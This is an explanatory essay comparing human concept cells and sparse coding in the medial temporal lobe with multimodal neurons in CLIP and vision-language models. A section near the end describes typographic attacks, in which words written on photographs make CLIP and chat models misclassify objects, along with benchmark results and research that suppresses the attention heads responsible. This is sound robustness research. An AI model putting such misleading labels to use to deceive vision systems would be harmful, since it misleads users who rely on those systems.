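The 2005 report of concept cells revived the idea of grandmother cells. In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that his colleagues had dismissed them too quickly. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes his definition, in which "a given unit (neuron) codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly help to represent anything else. Several neurons may code for the same thing. Bowers explains in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that a neuron may also respond weakly to similar things, because the brain identifies the thing only when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

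By this standard, a neuron that fires strongly to Jennifer Aniston and weakly to Lisa Kudrow could still be an Aniston cell. A neuron that responds equally to both is harder to classify, and most MTL neurons with several preferred pictures respond to them in much the same way. Almost any set of responses could be said to code for a single concept if researchers could choose the concept afterwards, for example by saying that this neuron codes for these two actresses from *Friends*.

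Bowers wrote that what matters is whether a neuron "codes for more than one thing", not whether it responds to more than one. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, complain that he never defines "codes for", and they suggest an interpretation using a model of reading with a layer of units for letters and a layer with one unit for each word. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue". Activity is therefore spread over several units, even though the knowledge of each word depends on a single word unit. If the unit for "time" is removed, the model no longer treats "time" as a word. On this reading, Bowers's hypothesis is about which connections store the knowledge, and recordings of activity can't confirm it. Someone would have to remove the cells and see what the patient no longer knows, as Lettvin's surgeon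 did.

Like the neurons for coloured shapes in Thorpe's example, the letter layer of this model is both a local code (for letters) and a distributed one (for words).

Plaut and McClelland's main objection is that nobody can say what counts as the "one thing" a unit represents. Bowers had presumably never seen this morning's piece of toast before, so he can't have had a cell for it. He may have a cell for toast in general, but kinds of toast differ in ways that sometimes matter, and however finely a local code divides them, one unit will represent things that a person can tell apart. If each remembered piece of toast has its own unit instead, recognizing a new piece depends on many units at once, and the code is no longer local.

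In a 2010 reply, which he quotes in the later article, Bowers said that his theory covers only familiar things. McClelland would need a cell for one tulip on his dining table only if he could tell it apart from the others. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough, and neurons at earlier stages of the visual system can represent what this particular tulip looks like. I think this fairly answers the objection about numbers of neurons, but Bowers thereby concedes that much of what a person sees has a distributed code.

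Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, preferred to treat local and distributed codes as ends of a scale and to measure where a brain area falls on it. They argued that the recordings rule out grandmother cells in the sense of a single neuron for each concept, because the chance of an electrode landing on the only Aniston neuron among a billion is negligible. The term can also mean many neurons that all respond to one concept and nothing else, but no experiment could prove that, because a picture not yet tested might elicit a response.

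Some of the disagreement is only about words. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that researchers never settled whether a grandmother cell should respond to smells and sounds as well as sights, or whether it should respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general. Roy (2020), in a commentary on that article, argues that concept cells are grandmother cells. He reasons that if one neuron's activity has a meaning, the neuron can't be part of a population code. But a neuron can seem to have one clear meaning just because the experimenters tested few stimuli, and we can calculate how often that should happen.

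### How few neurons respond to each concept?

In a typical session, researchers record from a few dozen of the MTL's roughly one billion neurons and show about a hundred of the tens of thousands of things a patient would recognize. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimates from such small samples how sparse the whole code is. It defines sparseness, $a$, as the share of all recognizable things that a neuron responds to. The average of $a$ across neurons equals the average share of neurons that respond to a given thing, because both are the share of all neuron-and-thing pairs that produce a response. A grandmother cell responds to only one of the $U$ things a person recognizes, so it has $a = 1/U$. A fully distributed code has $a = 1/2$.

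Suppose that a neuron responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures. If every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density of $a$ as

$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 2%. For a neuron that responds to none, the mean is still about 1%, because 100 pictures are too few to rule out small values, so we can learn little from a single neuron.

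Waydo and colleagues got further by analysing each session as a whole. They counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that elicited at least one response, then calculated the probability of those two counts for each value of $a$. This method also uses the silent neurons. Their sessions averaged 42 units and 88 pictures, which makes 3,696 pairs of unit and picture, so 20 responses would suggest that $a$ is about 0.54%.

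They applied the method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With a response threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, the resulting curve had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%. With a threshold of three, the mean was 1.2% and the peak was at 0.70%. They concluded that $a$ most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. For comparison, they cited about 33% for neurons in a visual area of the monkey's temporal lobe.

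In an MTL with a billion neurons, even 0.2% is two million neurons for each concept. If a person knows 20,000 concepts, each neuron responds to an average of 0.002 × 20,000 = 40 of them. An experimenter would rarely notice that a neuron responds to more than one. The table gives the chance that a neuron responds to none, one, or more than one of 100 test pictures, assuming that it responds to a random set of concepts.

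| Pictures that elicit a response | Sparse code, 40 concepts per neuron | Local code, one concept per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 99.5% |
| One | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 0% |

Roy's argument fails because, under the sparse code, nine in ten of the neurons that respond to any picture would respond to exactly one. Each of these would look like a grandmother cell, even though it would have about 39 other preferred concepts that nobody tested.

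The codes also differ in how often researchers should find a responsive neuron, and the evidence on this clearly favours the sparse code. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* reports that 785 of 4,917 units, or 16%, responded to at least one of 100 pictures. The rates predicted in the table are 18% for the sparse code, which is close to this result, and 0.5% for the local one. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, a chapter sympathetic to grandmother cells, acknowledges that the hit rate seems too high for them.

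One could defend the local code by assuming that the MTL represents far fewer than 20,000 things. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli that Waydo and colleagues attributed to each neuron might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland answer that $a$ is calculated over distinct things, so if a neuron responds to only one thing and $a$ is 0.2%, there can be only 500 things in total. They consider this far too few, and it is far too few to cover everything a person can recognize. But Waydo and colleagues raise the possibility that these neurons represent only recent or familiar things, perhaps a few hundred at a time. In that case, a neuron might respond to only one or a few of them. Neurons that respond to two co-stars would still be evidence against a strictly local code, but the number of concepts per neuron could be much lower than 40.

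The model also fits part of the data poorly. With $a$ at 0.54%, it predicts an average of 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 pictures that elicit a response per session, but the actual averages were 7.9 and 16.4. Waydo and colleagues thought the overall agreement was very good, given how much the sessions varied, but only about half as many units responded as predicted. Those units must have averaged about two pictures each or more, compared with a predicted 1.3. This is probably because the model gives every neuron the same $a$, whereas some neurons may not represent concepts at all and others may represent more than the average. When the researchers left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean $a$ rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

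Other biases make the estimate too high. Electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session, and there may be many. In the rat hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers usually identify only one to five. The patients also saw pictures of things they knew well, which elicit more responses. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound.

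### Capacity and fast learning

People often object that the brain would run out of neurons if it used grandmother cells. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao argued in an interview that nobody has six billion cells for the world's six billion people. Bowers replies that a person needs cells only for the people they know. A billion neurons divided among 20,000 concepts would leave 50,000 for each. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, also found that grandmother cells can store information efficiently, provided that other cells represent the input with a distributed code.

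Still, a sparse code has far more room. If each concept activates $k$ of $N$ units, the number of possible patterns is

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

With 1,000 units, a local code can form 1,000 patterns. A code with two active units can form 499,500, and a code with ten active units can form about 2.6 × 10²³. Most of those patterns are too similar to others to be useful, but a brain would need only a tiny fraction of them. If 20,000 concepts had random ten-unit patterns, only one or two of the 200 million possible pairs would share five or more units.

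The stronger argument for sparseness is about learning. Suppose a person meets a friend in a café and the brain has to link the friend to the café. In 1969, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described a simple memory network that links two patterns of activity by switching on the connection from every active unit in the first to every active unit in the second. When the first pattern later serves as a cue, a unit becomes active if all of its connections from the cue's active units are on.

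With 1,000 units on each side, there are a million possible connections. A link between two ten-unit patterns switches on 100 of them. After 1,000 such links, fewer than 10% of the connections are on, and the chance that a unit that should stay silent has all ten connections needed to activate it is negligible. A link between two 500-unit patterns switches on 250,000 connections. After only 20 links, 99.7% of the connections are on, and a cue wrongly activates nearly half of the units that should stay silent. The network can therefore store a sparse link after one exposure without damaging earlier ones. With dense patterns, it would have to make small adjustments over many repetitions to keep the links from interfering with each other.

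Plaut and McClelland give a similar explanation for the different codes that artificial networks learn. When similar inputs need similar outputs, training tends to produce dense activity, which helps the network generalize. When similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as with words and faces, training produces sparser activity, which reduces interference. Events are an extreme case of unrelated outputs, because a friend's appearance gives no clue to which café they will be in. A patient who links a relative to the Eiffel Tower after seeing one picture needs a code that can store such an arbitrary pairing.

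A local code would produce even less interference than a sparse one, but it would not allow related concepts to share neurons. De Falco and colleagues found that related concepts do share a few.

### Visual features, whole episodes and words

Three lines of recent work challenge the view that MTL neurons respond to concepts in a sparse and invariant way. Cao and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that seem to respond to visual features of faces. Such a neuron responds to faces in one region of an abstract space where faces that look alike lie close together. Visual similarity could then explain some responses that other researchers had attributed to a patient's associations.

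Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the patients saw each picture only once and that a response had to exceed the baseline by just two standard deviations. If spike counts are normally distributed, chance alone would produce such a response to about 2.3% of pictures, close to the 2.8% that responsive units responded to in the 2005 study. But chance responses should be scattered over the whole space, so they don't explain why responses would cluster in a region. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the regions look arbitrary, with weak responses to many faces inside them and strong responses to many outside. They add that the faces within a region may be related in meaning as well as appearance.

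Their other argument, that a latency of 438 milliseconds is too long for visual perception, is weaker, because a late response can still depend on what a face looks like. Quian Quiroga also led the 2005 study, so he is defending his own interpretation. The best evidence for it is that some of these neurons respond to written names, which don't look like faces. But many neurons that respond to a picture do not respond to the name, and visual features could explain some of those responses.

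Kolibius and colleagues question what the neurons represent. They propose that some hippocampal neurons represent a whole episode, such as meeting a particular friend in a particular café, rather than the friend or the café. In their first experiment, 16 patients saw a picture of an animal, then two pictures of faces or places, and imagined a story that connected all three. Later, they saw the animal again and tried to recall the other pictures. The researchers looked for neurons that fired unusually strongly both when a patient imagined a particular story and when the patient remembered it.

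The researchers found 136 episode neurons among 585 neurons, significantly more than when they shuffled the episodes, and 117 of these responded to just one episode. Neurons that responded to the animal's picture might have produced this result, so they excluded those neurons. In a second experiment, with 14 patients, they also showed every picture six times after the memory task to identify concept cells. They still found 38 episode neurons among 216. A much looser criterion for concept cells raised their number from 58 to 155, but the number of episode neurons fell only from 38 to 36.

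Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that the patients learned and recalled each story only once, so it is unclear how reliable the match between learning and recall is. Kolibius and colleagues deliberately used one trial per story, because people remember real events after experiencing them once and each recall may change the memory. A more serious objection is that the patient may have thought of the same concept both times. The extra pictures in the second experiment address this only if one of them showed that concept. If a patient imagined the animal at a birthday party, a neuron for birthday parties would fire during both learning and recall, and the researchers would count it as an episode neuron.

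To separate the two explanations, a patient has to remember two episodes that involve the same person. Rey and colleagues did this with their stories about Jackie Chan and found almost no neurons that distinguished the stories, but their patients went through each story many times. Nobody seems to have tested two overlapping episodes that the patient experiences only once. One of Kolibius and colleagues' own results also fits poorly with their account. Once they allowed for the smaller number of forgotten episodes, episode neurons were no less common for forgotten episodes than for remembered ones. Both kinds of neuron could exist, and the code would be sparse with either.

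The evidence on words challenges sparseness more directly. Franch and colleagues (2026) report that the meaning of words is spread over many hippocampal neurons with mixed selectivity, each responding to several unrelated kinds of meaning. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reaches a similar conclusion about pictures. Its decoders identified a picture's category, out of five, by combining information from many of the 721 neurons, each of which contributed only during short parts of the recording.

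Mixed selectivity alone is not evidence against a sparse code, because even a neuron that responds to only 40 of 20,000 concepts will usually respond to unrelated ones. Plaut and McClelland therefore distinguish the share of neurons that respond to a concept, which determines how sparse the code is, from the variety of concepts that a neuron responds to.

Neurons can also code a category differently from its individual members. If a patient knows 500 animals and each activates a random 0.2% of neurons, 63% of neurons respond to at least one animal. The code is then sparse for "tiger" and distributed for "animal". However, this can't fully explain a decoder's success in an experiment with far fewer pictures.

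Researchers who look for concept cells may also be ignoring weak responses. Waydo and colleagues counted each neuron as either responding or not, and their estimate more than doubled when they lowered the threshold from five standard deviations to three. Even a very selective neuron fires outside its strong responses. Rey and colleagues describe one in the hippocampus that fired 45% of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge and the other 55% during other pictures or between trials. If small changes in such firing carry information, a decoder can add them up over many neurons, and the same neurons could have a sparse code in their strong responses and a distributed one in their weak ones. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the findings.

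Katlowitz and colleagues report that hippocampal responses to words depend on context. This need not conflict with the finding that some neurons responded to Jackie Chan in the same way in every story, because the meaning of a word often changes with the words around it, while Chan remains the same person. A neuron that tracks meaning should respond differently to "bank" in a sentence about rivers than in one about money. The neuron that fired at "he" only when the pronoun referred to Shrek also depended on context in this way. The findings would conflict only if a neuron's response to the same concept, with the same meaning, changed with the situation.

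### Where is the knowledge itself?

If concept cells are pointers, destroying them should leave a person's knowledge largely intact, as removing much of the MTL did in patient H.M. Researchers later attributed the subtle deficits in his general knowledge to damage that extended into the anterior (front) temporal lobe. He also knew that he'd had a birthday party years before his surgery, but he had lost the links between the event, the place and the people, and couldn't remember where it was or who came.

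Semantic dementia has roughly the opposite effect. The anterior temporal lobe wastes away, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are and what words mean. Their grammar, fluency and memory for events remain relatively well preserved. Brain scans show that the shrinkage can begin before the symptoms and tracks the early decline. Healthy volunteers also do worse on tasks that involve meaning, but not on other tasks, when researchers briefly disrupt their anterior temporal lobe with magnetic pulses.

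Arruda and Quian Quiroga connect this evidence with the hub-and-spokes model, in which each spoke is a region that handles one kind of information. For an apple, visual areas represent its shape and colour, and areas for movement and touch represent holding and eating it. The hub, in the anterior temporal lobe, combines these into a single concept that doesn't depend on any modality. Damage to one spoke should impair one kind of knowledge about apples, whereas damage to the hub should impair knowledge of apples however the patient encounters them. More recent scans suggest that the hub is graded, representing perceptual features towards the back and abstract, multimodal concepts towards the front.

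The brain therefore seems to have modality-invariant representations in at least two places, with different functions. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that the cortex organizes knowledge into categories, such as apples and bananas under fruit, and fruit under food, while the hippocampus links things that a person happened to experience together. One hippocampal neuron they describe responded to the inside and outside of an airplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. These would not normally belong to the same category. But they acknowledge that it is impossible to tell whether the neuron reflects the patient's knowledge that Nielsen was in the film or a memory of watching it.

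The lesions also matter to the dispute about grandmother cells, because Bowers's hypothesis is about how people identify familiar things. Bowers, Martin and Gale apply it to the visual system in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. H.M. could identify familiar things without most of his MTL. So even if a hippocampal neuron responded only to Jennifer Aniston, it would not be the cell by which a patient recognizes her. Researchers would need to look for such a cell in the visual cortex or the anterior temporal lobe, and very few have recorded from single neurons in the human anterior temporal lobe. Whether the hub uses a sparse code or a distributed one is still unknown.

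## Do artificial networks have single neurons that respond to a concept in both images and text?

Several artificial networks have single neurons that respond to a concept in both images and text, but in the best-studied case the text is a word inside a picture. Searching for these neurons is easier in a network than in a brain, because a researcher can record the activity of every unit while the network processes any number of pictures.

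### How the neurons in CLIP came to light

Goh and colleagues studied the image encoders of several versions of CLIP and focused on a mid-sized one, whose second-to-last layer has about 2,560 neurons. For each neuron, they looked at the images from a large dataset that activated it most. They also used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise a neuron's activity. If a neuron responds to both faces and words, the program tends to mix the two in one image, so they added a term that pushes the image towards one theme at a time. Finally, they made images of English words and noted which words activated the neuron most.

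These methods show only what a neuron responds to most strongly. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues also divided the range of activity into equal steps, from the strongest inhibition to the strongest activation, and sampled the same number of images from each. More than 1,500 images were then sorted into categories by someone who couldn't see the activity levels. The results show how reliably a strong response indicates the concept, but not how many pictures of the concept fail to produce one.

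In a sample of 50 neurons from this layer, the researchers could interpret 76%. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to things that seem unrelated, and the remaining 6% made no sense to them. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The researchers did not count how many neurons responded to both pictures and words.

### People, regions and emotions

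The Spider-Man neuron responds to the hero and the word "spider", but also to Peter Parker, the hero's everyday identity, and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man comics and films. Goh and colleagues therefore compare such neurons to topics rather than to individual people or things.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a Donald Trump neuron in CLIP more closely, using about 650 labelled images. Among images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it less. Its activity fell 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. A human concept cell that is almost silent at rest cannot show a similar drop, because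 its firing rate can hardly fall further. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every version of CLIP the researchers checked.

Region neurons respond to a region's place names, architecture and clothing, to the faces of its most common ethnic group, and often to its position on an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of neurons are region neurons, or up to 8% on a looser definition. Across more than 400 labelled images, an East Africa neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names. Its medium activity, which is far more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of the people pictured, a pattern that the top images alone would not have shown.

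Dozens of CLIP's neurons respond to emotions. A happiness neuron responds to both smiles and the word "joy". CLIP has far fewer emotion neurons than English has emotion words, and it represents the other emotions with combinations of neurons. A success neuron and a grumpiness neuron contribute most to matching an image with "I feel jealous", while "bored" combines neurons for relaxed and grumpy. To check this, the researchers artificially raised the activation of the main neuron in each combination while the model processed a blank image, and the match with the emotion word improved.

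Most of the people CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own. The Trump neuron helps to represent Pence, and Jennifer Aniston activates a neuron for the television series *Friends*. This is a sparse code, which can identify a category from only a few neurons. When Goh and colleagues trained a classifier to use an average of three neurons per category, the right answer was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Random guessing would achieve 0.5%.

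### Words that the network sees

Like the Spider-Man neuron, the other neurons are all in CLIP's image encoder, so they receive words as pixels. Typed text goes to the text encoder, which has separate units. A response to a word in an image is weaker evidence of invariance than a response to both image and text inputs.

A photograph of a lemon and the printed word "lemon" have almost no shapes in common, yet a neuron for the colour yellow responds to images of the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another neuron responds to "thank you", "merci" and "danke". Spelling can't explain either case, though it does explain some others, such as a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers found no words in non-Latin scripts that the model connected with their meanings.

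### When a label overrides the object

If a neuron responds to a written word as it does to the object, writing the word on an image can activate it. Goh and colleagues tested this by writing a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With "trash", CLIP classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers, although the writing changed less than 8% of the pixels. With "shark", it classified 62.2% as sharks. With "$$$", it classified 36.4% as piggy banks, because the neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "$$$". The researchers had searched for words that work well, so a typical word would be less effective.

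Newer models still make this typographic error, though much less often. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, and asked models to choose between the object and the word. As a control, they covered the writing with the colour of the note. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy was an average of 26 percentage points lower when the word was visible. The table gives their results for one CLIP model and several chat models.

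| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

This version of CLIP chose the written word about twice as often as the object, whereas guessing would choose each half the time. The LLaVA models use the same image encoder, yet the larger one identified the object correctly 85% of the time, so the encoder's output must still contain most of the information about the object.

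*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) included a harder test, with misleading words that a vision-language model had chosen to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini scored 99% on the sticky notes but 54.8% on the harder test, where the open model InternVL3.5 scored 4.5%. The newest models in both studies date from 2025, so the frontier models of late 2026 may do better.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the error comes from the word's meaning or its appearance. On 600 mislabelled pictures, two open models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Blurring the word, changing its font or otherwise altering its appearance raised this only to 64.6%. Removing the word, or replacing it with a neutral word or nonsense letters, raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for pictures without the label. The error depends mainly on the word's meaning, as one would expect if the word activates the same representation as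 the object it names.

However, CLIP's final layer as a whole distinguishes a written word from a picture of the thing it names, even if some of its neurons don't. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used photographs from 100 categories, each with the name of a different category written on it. They trained linear probes on the final layer of several CLIP models, and the probes identified the written word with over 99% accuracy. To do that, a probe has to distinguish the word "goose" from a picture of a goose. CLIP still mistakes the word for the bird because it compares the whole embedding with the text "goose", and both the word and the bird raise that similarity. The word and the thing often appear together in ordinary photographs, so training puts little pressure on the model to separate them.

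Information about the object and information about the written word also take partly separate routes through the network. In these versions of CLIP, the image encoder is a transformer, whose attention heads move information between different parts of the picture. Hufe and colleagues found that information about the object builds up gradually over the layers, while information about the written word appears suddenly in the second half. They ranked the heads by how much they attend to writing and switched them off one at a time, stopping before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a percentage point. Switching off at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with a wrong label written on them by up to 22 percentage points.

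In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result without labelled data. They trained a separate sparse dictionary for each attention head and found that most entries for a given head concerned either objects or writing, but rarely both. When they turned the writing heads' attention away from the picture, accuracy on mislabelled images rose by as much as 46.9%, while accuracy on general image recognition fell by up to 1%. CLIP's invariance therefore arises in its last layers, from parts that are mostly specific to one form of input.

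People make a related mistake in the Stroop task, where they have to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. The word slows them down and causes errors, an effect that depends on having learned to read (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Teker, Xiao and colleagues (*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) gave the task to CLIP, which identified the word in 97.8% of the mismatched images but the ink colour in only about 20%. When they scrambled the letters into a nonword, CLIP named the ink colour 78% of the time.

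Instructions help chat models, but not reliably. Teker and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a model from Alibaba, to name the ink colour in mismatched images. It was right 60% of the time, but only 31% when they also told it to ignore the written word. People are slower on mismatched words but still mostly right. Goh and colleagues note that CLIP can't spend more time processing a harder picture.

### A language model that had only read text

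CLIP learned from images and text together, so it's not very surprising that some of its neurons respond to a concept in both. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a system whose two halves had learned separately. They compare this case to the one William Molyneux raised with John Locke in 1688, when he asked whether a blind person who gained sight would recognize by eye an object known only by touch.

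The system's language model, GPT-J, was trained only on text, and its image encoder, BEIT, only on images. The only trained link between them was a linear map, which other researchers had fitted on captioned images without changing either model. The map turns each image into 196 vectors that GPT-J processes as if they were tokens.

These vectors don't resemble the words for what the picture shows. Schwettmann and colleagues found the five tokens nearest to each vector and scored how well they described the picture. The score was 19.2, the same as for random vectors, while GPT-J's own captions scored 23.6. Since the captions were good, GPT-J must have turned the picture into words somewhere inside the model.

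To find where, the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to a word in the caption. For neuron $k$ and word $c$, the estimate is

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the neuron's activity and $y_c$ is the score that the model gives the word. If a neuron's activity is 3 and each extra unit of activity raises the score for "horse" by 0.2, it contributes 0.6. This is roughly how much the score would fall if someone silenced the neuron.

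An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and researchers can translate that vector into the words it makes more likely. For example, neuron 2019 in layer 14 is active on the parts of a picture that show a horse, and it promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". The words from high-scoring neurons generally matched the picture, scoring 23.4 compared with 21.7 when the researchers shuffled the pairings. Only half of the high-scoring neurons produced readable lists of words, and the comparison leaves out the rest.

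The neurons also affect the caption. Silencing the 6,400 highest-scoring ones reduced the probability of the chosen word by 80% on average, while silencing as many random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. Those 6,400 are only 1.4% of GPT-J's MLP neurons, which number about 459,000. But they are still thousands of neurons for one word in one caption, so the horse neuron is far from the only one the model uses to produce the word "horse".

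Here, "multimodal" refers to a link from one modality to the other, since these experiments measured how neurons respond to pictures and which words they promote. To pass test 1, the same neuron would also have to respond when the model reads "horse".

### How many neurons do the modalities share?

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares how neurons in the same model respond to visual and text tokens. Some neurons activate strongly for certain visual tokens and hardly at all for text, and others do the reverse. A third group responds to matching concepts in both. Because pictures and words enter the model through different channels, these neurons are better candidates for test 1 than the ones in CLIP.

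*NeuPAT* (2026) gives approximate shares for the language-model part of a multimodal model:

| Type of neuron | Share | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 45% | Strong to both kinds of input |
| Language-associated | 20% | Mainly to text |
| Multimodal-adaptive | 20% | Mainly to images |
| Reserve | 15% | Weak to both |

The shares show how the model divides its capacity between images and text. They don't show that 45% of the neurons represent concepts regardless of modality. A neuron that responds to pictures of horses and to the word "tax" would also count as shared. A neuron that responds only to horses, in both pictures and text, might end up in the reserve group because it would be silent for most inputs.

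A better measure would hold the concept constant. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) does this by eliciting the same piece of knowledge with text, an image, or both. It ranks the neurons by their contribution in each case and compares the top 50, 100 or 1,000. The aim is to edit the neurons for each modality separately.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) identifies neurons that text-only and vision-language models both use for multi-step reasoning. Switching these off reduced three vision-language models' scores to zero on every measure, while switching off the same number of random neurons caused only a moderate drop. The zero scores suggest that the models could no longer produce usable answers, so this is weak evidence about any particular concept.

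There seems to be less work on sound. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) examines whether multimodal models use shared mechanisms for emotion in voices and faces. This is closer to the experiments with spoken names than the work on CLIP is.

### Comparing networks with the hippocampus

If CLIP has units like concept cells, its activity might resemble activity in the hippocampus more closely than the activity of a network trained only on images does. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, using existing functional MRI scans of five healthy people who had seen 50 pictures 35 times each. Functional MRI tracks neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, and gives one value for each voxel, a block of tissue typically a few millimetres across.

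A network's units don't correspond to voxels, so the researchers compared the two indirectly. They calculated how much the pattern of voxel activity differed between each pair of pictures, which gave 1,225 differences for the 50 pictures. They did the same for each network's activity, then correlated the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that pictures with similar activity patterns in the brain region tend to have similar patterns in the network. The researchers tested four multimodal networks (including CLIP's image encoder), eight image-only networks and three language models. The language models received the phrase "a photo of" followed by the name of the object.

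Across the whole hippocampus, the five people's patterns did not agree, so the networks had no reliable signal to match. The researchers therefore kept only the 30 voxels that responded most strongly to any picture, where agreement between people was above chance. In these voxels, the multimodal networks as a group matched the hippocampus significantly better than the image-only networks or the language models did, and as well as the noise in the data allowed.

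This result is suggestive at best. With only five participants, no comparison between individual networks was significant, including the one between CLIP and its image-only counterpart. The multimodal networks' advantage appeared only after the researchers grouped the networks, and the groups also differed in training data and objectives. The multimodal networks also had a significant advantage in the fusiform region, a visual area outside the MTL. The participants saw only pictures, so the experiment couldn't test whether words evoke the same hippocampal patterns.

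Voxels also could not show concept cells, whatever the stimuli. Suppose a voxel contains 500,000 neurons and a random 0.5% of them respond to any given concept. Jackie Chan would then activate about 2,500 neurons, and the Eiffel Tower would activate a different 2,500. The number would vary by only about 50, or 2%, between concepts, so the scanner would record nearly the same value for both. It would also record much the same value if all 500,000 neurons responded slightly to everything. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) makes a finer comparison by identifying individual recording sites whose activity multimodal networks predict better than single-modality networks do, but each site still combines the activity of many neurons.

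### How the units compare with concept cells

On test 1, the Spider-Man and Trump neurons match the concept cells that respond to pictures and written names, since in both cases the word is seen. They do not match the cells that also respond to a spoken name. The neurons in chat models that respond to the same concept in visual and text tokens come closer to matching those cells, because the text never passes through the image encoder.

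Test 2 needs a different design in a network because a CLIP neuron, unlike a patient's neuron, gives exactly the same activity every time the network processes the same image. Repeating a stimulus therefore adds no information, and a researcher would have to compare the neuron's activity across many photographs of Trump with its activity across many images of his name in different fonts and sizes. The published plots for the Trump neuron compare him with other people and don't separate photographs from names.

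The typographic errors suggest that many units would fail, and in the opposite direction from concept cells. MTL units that respond to a person's picture usually don't respond to the written name, whereas in CLIP the written word often outweighs the object. Both imbalances are partly due to selection, because Rey and colleagues chose neurons that responded to pictures and Goh and colleagues chose words that fooled the model. But the sticky notes carried ordinary words, and OpenAI's CLIP still labeled the images by those words rather than by the objects.

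Another difference is that concept cells respond in a nearly all-or-none way, whereas the Trump neuron's activity declines gradually from Trump to Pence to people less connected to Trump. Some of this difference may come from the testing methods. Goh and colleagues sampled images that produced every level of activity, whereas researchers who record from patients count only responses above a high threshold.

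## Do images and text share the same directions inside a model?

Images and text share directions only partly, at least in CLIP. A concept's image direction and text direction have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.45, compared with near 0 for unrelated directions and about 0.83 for two estimates of the same direction. Chat models may share more in their middle layers, where researchers have found features that respond to a concept in both pictures and words. But most of these findings are individual examples, and few measure the angle between the image and text directions.

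The two modalities can share a direction even if no single neuron responds to both, because a direction can combine many neurons.

### The modality gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 5,000 pictures and their captions through CLIP and found that the image embeddings occupied one region of the shared space and the text embeddings another. They measured this separation, called the modality gap, as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which was 0.82. The maximum possible distance was 2, because CLIP's embeddings all have length 1. They also found gaps in models for video, medical images and protein sequences.

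CLIP can still match pictures with words because matching depends only on which word is nearest to the picture. Suppose an embedding has four numbers. The first two depend on the content, the third is high for every picture, and the fourth is high for every text.

| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Picture of a spider | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) |
| Picture of a tower | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
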